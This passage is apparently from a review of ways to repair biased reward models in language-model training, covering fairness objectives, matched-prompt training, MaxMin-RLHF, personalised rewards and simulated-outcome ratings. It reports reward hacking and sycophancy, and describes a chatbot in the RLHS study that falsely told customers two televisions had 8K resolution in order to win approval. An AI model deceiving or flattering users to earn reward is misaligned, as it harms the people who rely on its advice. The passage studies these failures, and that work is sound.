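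Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit fewer than 2% of a reward model's neurons to reduce bias from five surface features: length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by less than 0.2 points for both reward models tested, but the models became better at labelling training data for other language models. None of the five features concerns the user's state, though a reader with little English might benefit if length counted for less.

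### Retraining the reward model

Developers who can retrain the reward model can train it on counterexamples. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe in words what a reward model appears to favour. To check each description, they added the described feature to the losing answer in a pair, removed it from the winning one, and looked at whether the scores moved as predicted. One pattern they found was a preference for answers that repeat the user's details or emotional framing without adding anything. They then wrote such features into the worse answer of a pair, left the better answer unchanged, and retrained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer.

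Accuracy on a benchmark of reward-hacking tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7% for one of the three models, and from 76.9% to 78.0% for the one that started highest. On the sycophancy questions, the changes were +3.8, +1.0 and −2.4 points. The bias toward agreeing with the user was again among the hardest to shift.

Li and colleagues, who measured how often reward models agree with different groups, also propose a repair called Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). They had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of various groups and collected pairs of answers that a reward model scored very differently. FaRM retrains the model to minimise

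$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are two groups' answers to the same question, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\theta_0$ for their original values. λ is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the λ used for the penalty above. The first term pulls the two scores together, and the second, the regularisation term, keeps the network close to its original state. Without the second term, a network that gave every answer the same score would be a perfect solution.

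For a reward model built on Llama, the average agreement disparity fell from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points, but accuracy on RewardBench fell from 94.5% to 86.1% on reasoning and from 84.9% to 73.9% on difficult chat questions. Li and colleagues describe the overall loss as about 8% and acknowledge that agreement can decline for groups the model had served well. Any loss of accuracy would narrow the disparity somewhat, since a reward model that guessed at random would agree with every group half the time.

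FaRM also solves a different problem from the one distressed users face. It makes a reward model score two groups' opinions equally, whoever is asking. A model could do this and still give worse advice a higher score when the prompt mentions panic.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) builds the fairness condition into the original training. The reward model learns from preference data as usual, but training penalises it whenever its average predicted probability of the raters' choice differs between groups by more than a set tolerance. A score offset can't affect that probability. One version compares groups only within categories that may legitimately matter, so a teaching chatbot, for instance, could take account of a pupil's age but would have to ignore gender.

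The gap between groups provably stays within the tolerance plus some slack. Part of that slack shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size, so it is ten times as large if that group has a hundredth as many examples. This makes the guarantee weakest for rare kinds of user. The guarantee also covers agreement with raters' choices, which is the wrong target if persuadable users supplied those choices. Distress can't be treated quite like either age or gender, because it should change some answers but not others.

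### Training the policy on matched prompts

Demir and colleagues, who used prompt swaps to separate score offsets from ranking effects, tried four changes to the policy's training. All four use pairs of prompts that differ only in a stated race or gender that shouldn't matter.

The most direct method, Response Matching, penalises the policy if the words it is likely to write next differ between the two prompts. Small differences still accumulated over a long answer. In one sample, a white user and a black user both asked how to reach a long-term savings goal. The policy advised the white user to pay off high-interest debt and claim an employer's matching retirement contributions. It gave the black user neither tip, but included a list of Black-led community organisations.

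Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under its own prompt, swaps words such as "she" and "he", scores it again under the other group's prompt, and uses the average. An answer that scores well for only one group therefore loses some of its reward. But an answer with scores of 10 and 2 averages 6 and still beats one that scores 5 for both groups, so the method can favour an answer with a large gap between groups.

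The third method, Reward Expectation Matching, is meant to equalise the average score of the answers written for each prompt. An offset does harm here because the reward model scored identical answers higher under the white prompt, so the two groups would have different averages even if their answers were equally good. To close that gap, training would push the policy towards lower-scoring answers for white users and higher-scoring ones for black users.

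The last method avoids this by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt. It minimises

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

where $y$ is an answer to prompt $x$, $y'$ is an answer to its counterpart $x'$, and $\tau$ swaps the gendered or racial words. Any offset for $x$ affects both terms in the first bracket and cancels.

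All four methods reached about the same general reward as plain GRPO. The three AI judges rated the same-prompt version best, and plain GRPO worst on each of the four criteria. The same-prompt version reduced the drift but didn't stop it. After training, answers written for a group still scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher under that group's prompt than the other group's reworded answers did. No method restored the even treatment the policy had shown before reinforcement learning.

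To use this method for distress, developers would need a counterpart to $\tau$ that turns a reply to a frightened person into the equivalent reply to a calm one. No list of rules can do that, though one is enough to swap "he" for "she". The method might still work for answers that never mention the user's state.

### The cost of ignoring what the user says

A reward model that ignores a cue can't react to it unfairly, and can't make good use of it either. For the girl recovering from anorexia, a sensible scorer prefers the diet plan by 1 point if it doesn't know about her illness and the cautious answer by 2.2 points if it does. A scorer that ignores the illness has to use one ranking for everyone who asks the question. If it goes by the average, it prefers the plan whenever

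$$(1-q)\times 1 - q\times 2.2 > 0$$

where $q$ is the share of askers with the illness. That holds for any share below 31%. People without anorexia lose nothing from this arrangement, so the whole cost lands on those who disclosed it.

Demir and colleagues limit this drawback by first sorting prompt pairs according to whether both prompts should get the same answer. Even for race and gender, about a third of their 2,582 pairs did not clearly call for the same answer. Some required different answers, such as a request for notable women film-makers, and for others it was reasonable to answer either the same way or differently. The share would probably be larger for pairs that differ in whether the user is distressed or in debt.

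They then trained a policy on a mixture, applying the fairness objective only to pairs that should get the same answer. According to the AI judges, answers that should depend on race or gender kept their quality, whereas under plain GRPO they got worse. But on a multiple-choice test, the policy trained with the same-prompt objective did worse than the plain GRPO policy on questions that require different treatment. It had evidently learned to ignore demographics somewhat even where they matter.

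### Other ways of combining preferences

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give up on a single reward. An algorithm sorts raters into groups by their choices while fitting a reward model to each group, and training then maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[\beta\, r_u(x,y)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. In the earlier case of hidden context, answer A was worth +1 to 90% of users and −20 to the rest, and B was worth 0 to everyone. Given those values, MaxMin-RLHF favours B, which is the better answer on average. It would also favour B if A cost the minority only 0.1, so a group with a mild dislike gets the same protection as one that faces real harm.

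Adding a constant to every score in a reward model is harmless in most training, but it can change the outcome here. If developers subtracted 30 from every score in the majority's reward model, comparisons between answers would stay the same, but the majority would now look worst off and the policy would switch to A. Developers would first have to make the groups' scores comparable, perhaps by measuring each against the base policy's average. *MPO* (2025) adds the practical objections that training is unstable and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation.

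Distributional reward models, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed along with their analysis of hidden context, predict a range of scores for each answer. The wide range for A would show developers that people disagree about it, and a cautious developer could rank answers by the low end of the range and choose B. But the low end comes from the same comparisons, so it can't show how badly A hurts the minority. Harmless differences in taste also widen the range.

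Personalised reward models learn what each user prefers, so the distressed minority could get B while everybody else gets A. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which develops such a model, warns that it may fit a user's past judgements too closely and exaggerate extreme preferences. The model also learns from little feedback, which may make its errors easier for a policy to exploit.

A personalised reward model can harm a persuadable user by predicting their ratings accurately. The gameable gamblers rated encouragement 4 points above an honest reply, and a reward model that learned this preference perfectly would train the policy to encourage them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues for personalisation but concedes that such a system could exploit emotional vulnerabilities and might, over time, shape a user's wishes to suit its own ends.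 *From Preference Data to Personalization* provides some evidence of a milder problem. It found that models agreed inappropriately more often when they had a profile or conversation that matched the user's views, although the users were synthetic.

*One Adapts to Any* suggests adding a shared safety model. If developers average its reward with the user's, the safety model has to score the encouraging reply more than 4 points below the honest one for the honest reply to come out ahead. A filter can block a dangerous answer however highly the user rates it, but only if it detects the danger.

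### Feedback other than immediate approval

Written rules move the choice from raters to whoever writes the rules. In experiments with an AI judge, *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that GRPO made a model more sycophantic when the judge's rubric defined good values as validation, deference or less correction. The experiments used one base model and one training method, but the mechanism, a biased reward, is familiar. A rubric that rewards making distressed users feel supported could therefore recreate the problem. One that rewards acknowledging the distress and correcting any mistake that affects the user's plans has a better chance of avoiding it.

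Experts can write such rules or compare answers themselves. They are more likely than ordinary raters to notice weak medical or financial advice, but they also disagree. OpenAI's clinicians agreed about three quarters of the time. If all the disagreement came from independent mistakes in choosing between two answers, each clinician would be wrong about 15% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be wrong about 6% of the time. If they disagree because they have different ideas of good care, extra votes won't resolve the disagreement.

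Rewards based on expert judgement or rules still score an answer before anyone has acted on it. *Position* (2026), which argues that language models should serve users' well-being, objects that labels from a single session favour whatever feels supportive at the time. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) makes a similar point about advice whose consequences come later.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy that collects ratings after the consequences are known. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so they simulated them. In their main setting, a simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products, decides whether to buy one and learns whether it meets their needs. The customer then says which of two conversations was better. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer and worked out the consequences, and the researchers trained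 smaller Llama models on 10,000 comparisons per task.

The customer's real benefit was scored as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. When customers rated conversations immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did. When customers gave their ratings after the outcome, both satisfaction and real benefit rose.

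The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People could barely tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought, which is a good reason not to rely on thumbs-up ratings.

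The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, which is part of the method's appeal. The chatbot's claims don't affect whether the simulated television has 8K resolution, so it gains nothing by lying about it. But a simulation can still be wrong about the person. If it gave the woman with the credit card debt an average income and some savings, splitting her money between the card and an index fund might turn out fine in the simulation. Her real situation unfolds over years and has no specification sheet to check. A single outcome can also mislead, since a gambler who wins by luck will be grateful for the encouragement. The simulation would have to use her circumstances and run many times.

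### Which repairs change the ranking

Equalising average scores across prompts can make a reward model look repaired when it isn't. In an earlier example, the woman's mention of panic left answer A at 1.2 and raised the more confident answer B from 0.4 to 1.6, so the average of the two rose from 0.8 to 1.4. Subtracting each prompt's average makes both averages zero, but B still leads by 0.4 when she mentions panic, and best-of-N still picks it.

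| Repair | Effect on a score offset | Effect on a harmful ranking effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting each prompt's average score | Removes it | None |
| Removing a direction that records only the user's state | Removes it | None |
| Reward Expectation Matching | Mistakes it for a difference between answers | Partial, and distorted by offsets |
| FaRM | None | None intended; evens out opinions for all users alike |
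| Penalty on one trait | None | Stops that trait from spreading, if the detector works |
| Choi and colleagues' constraints | None | Evens out agreement with raters |
| Matching answers under the same prompt | Cancels it | Reduces it for cues that shouldn't matter |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Can change which group looks worst off | Protects the group with the lowest score |
| Personalised rewards | None | Can correct it or make it worse, depending on what the user approves of |
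| Rules, experts and ratings after the outcome | None | Corrects it where the judge or simulation knows the user's circumstances |
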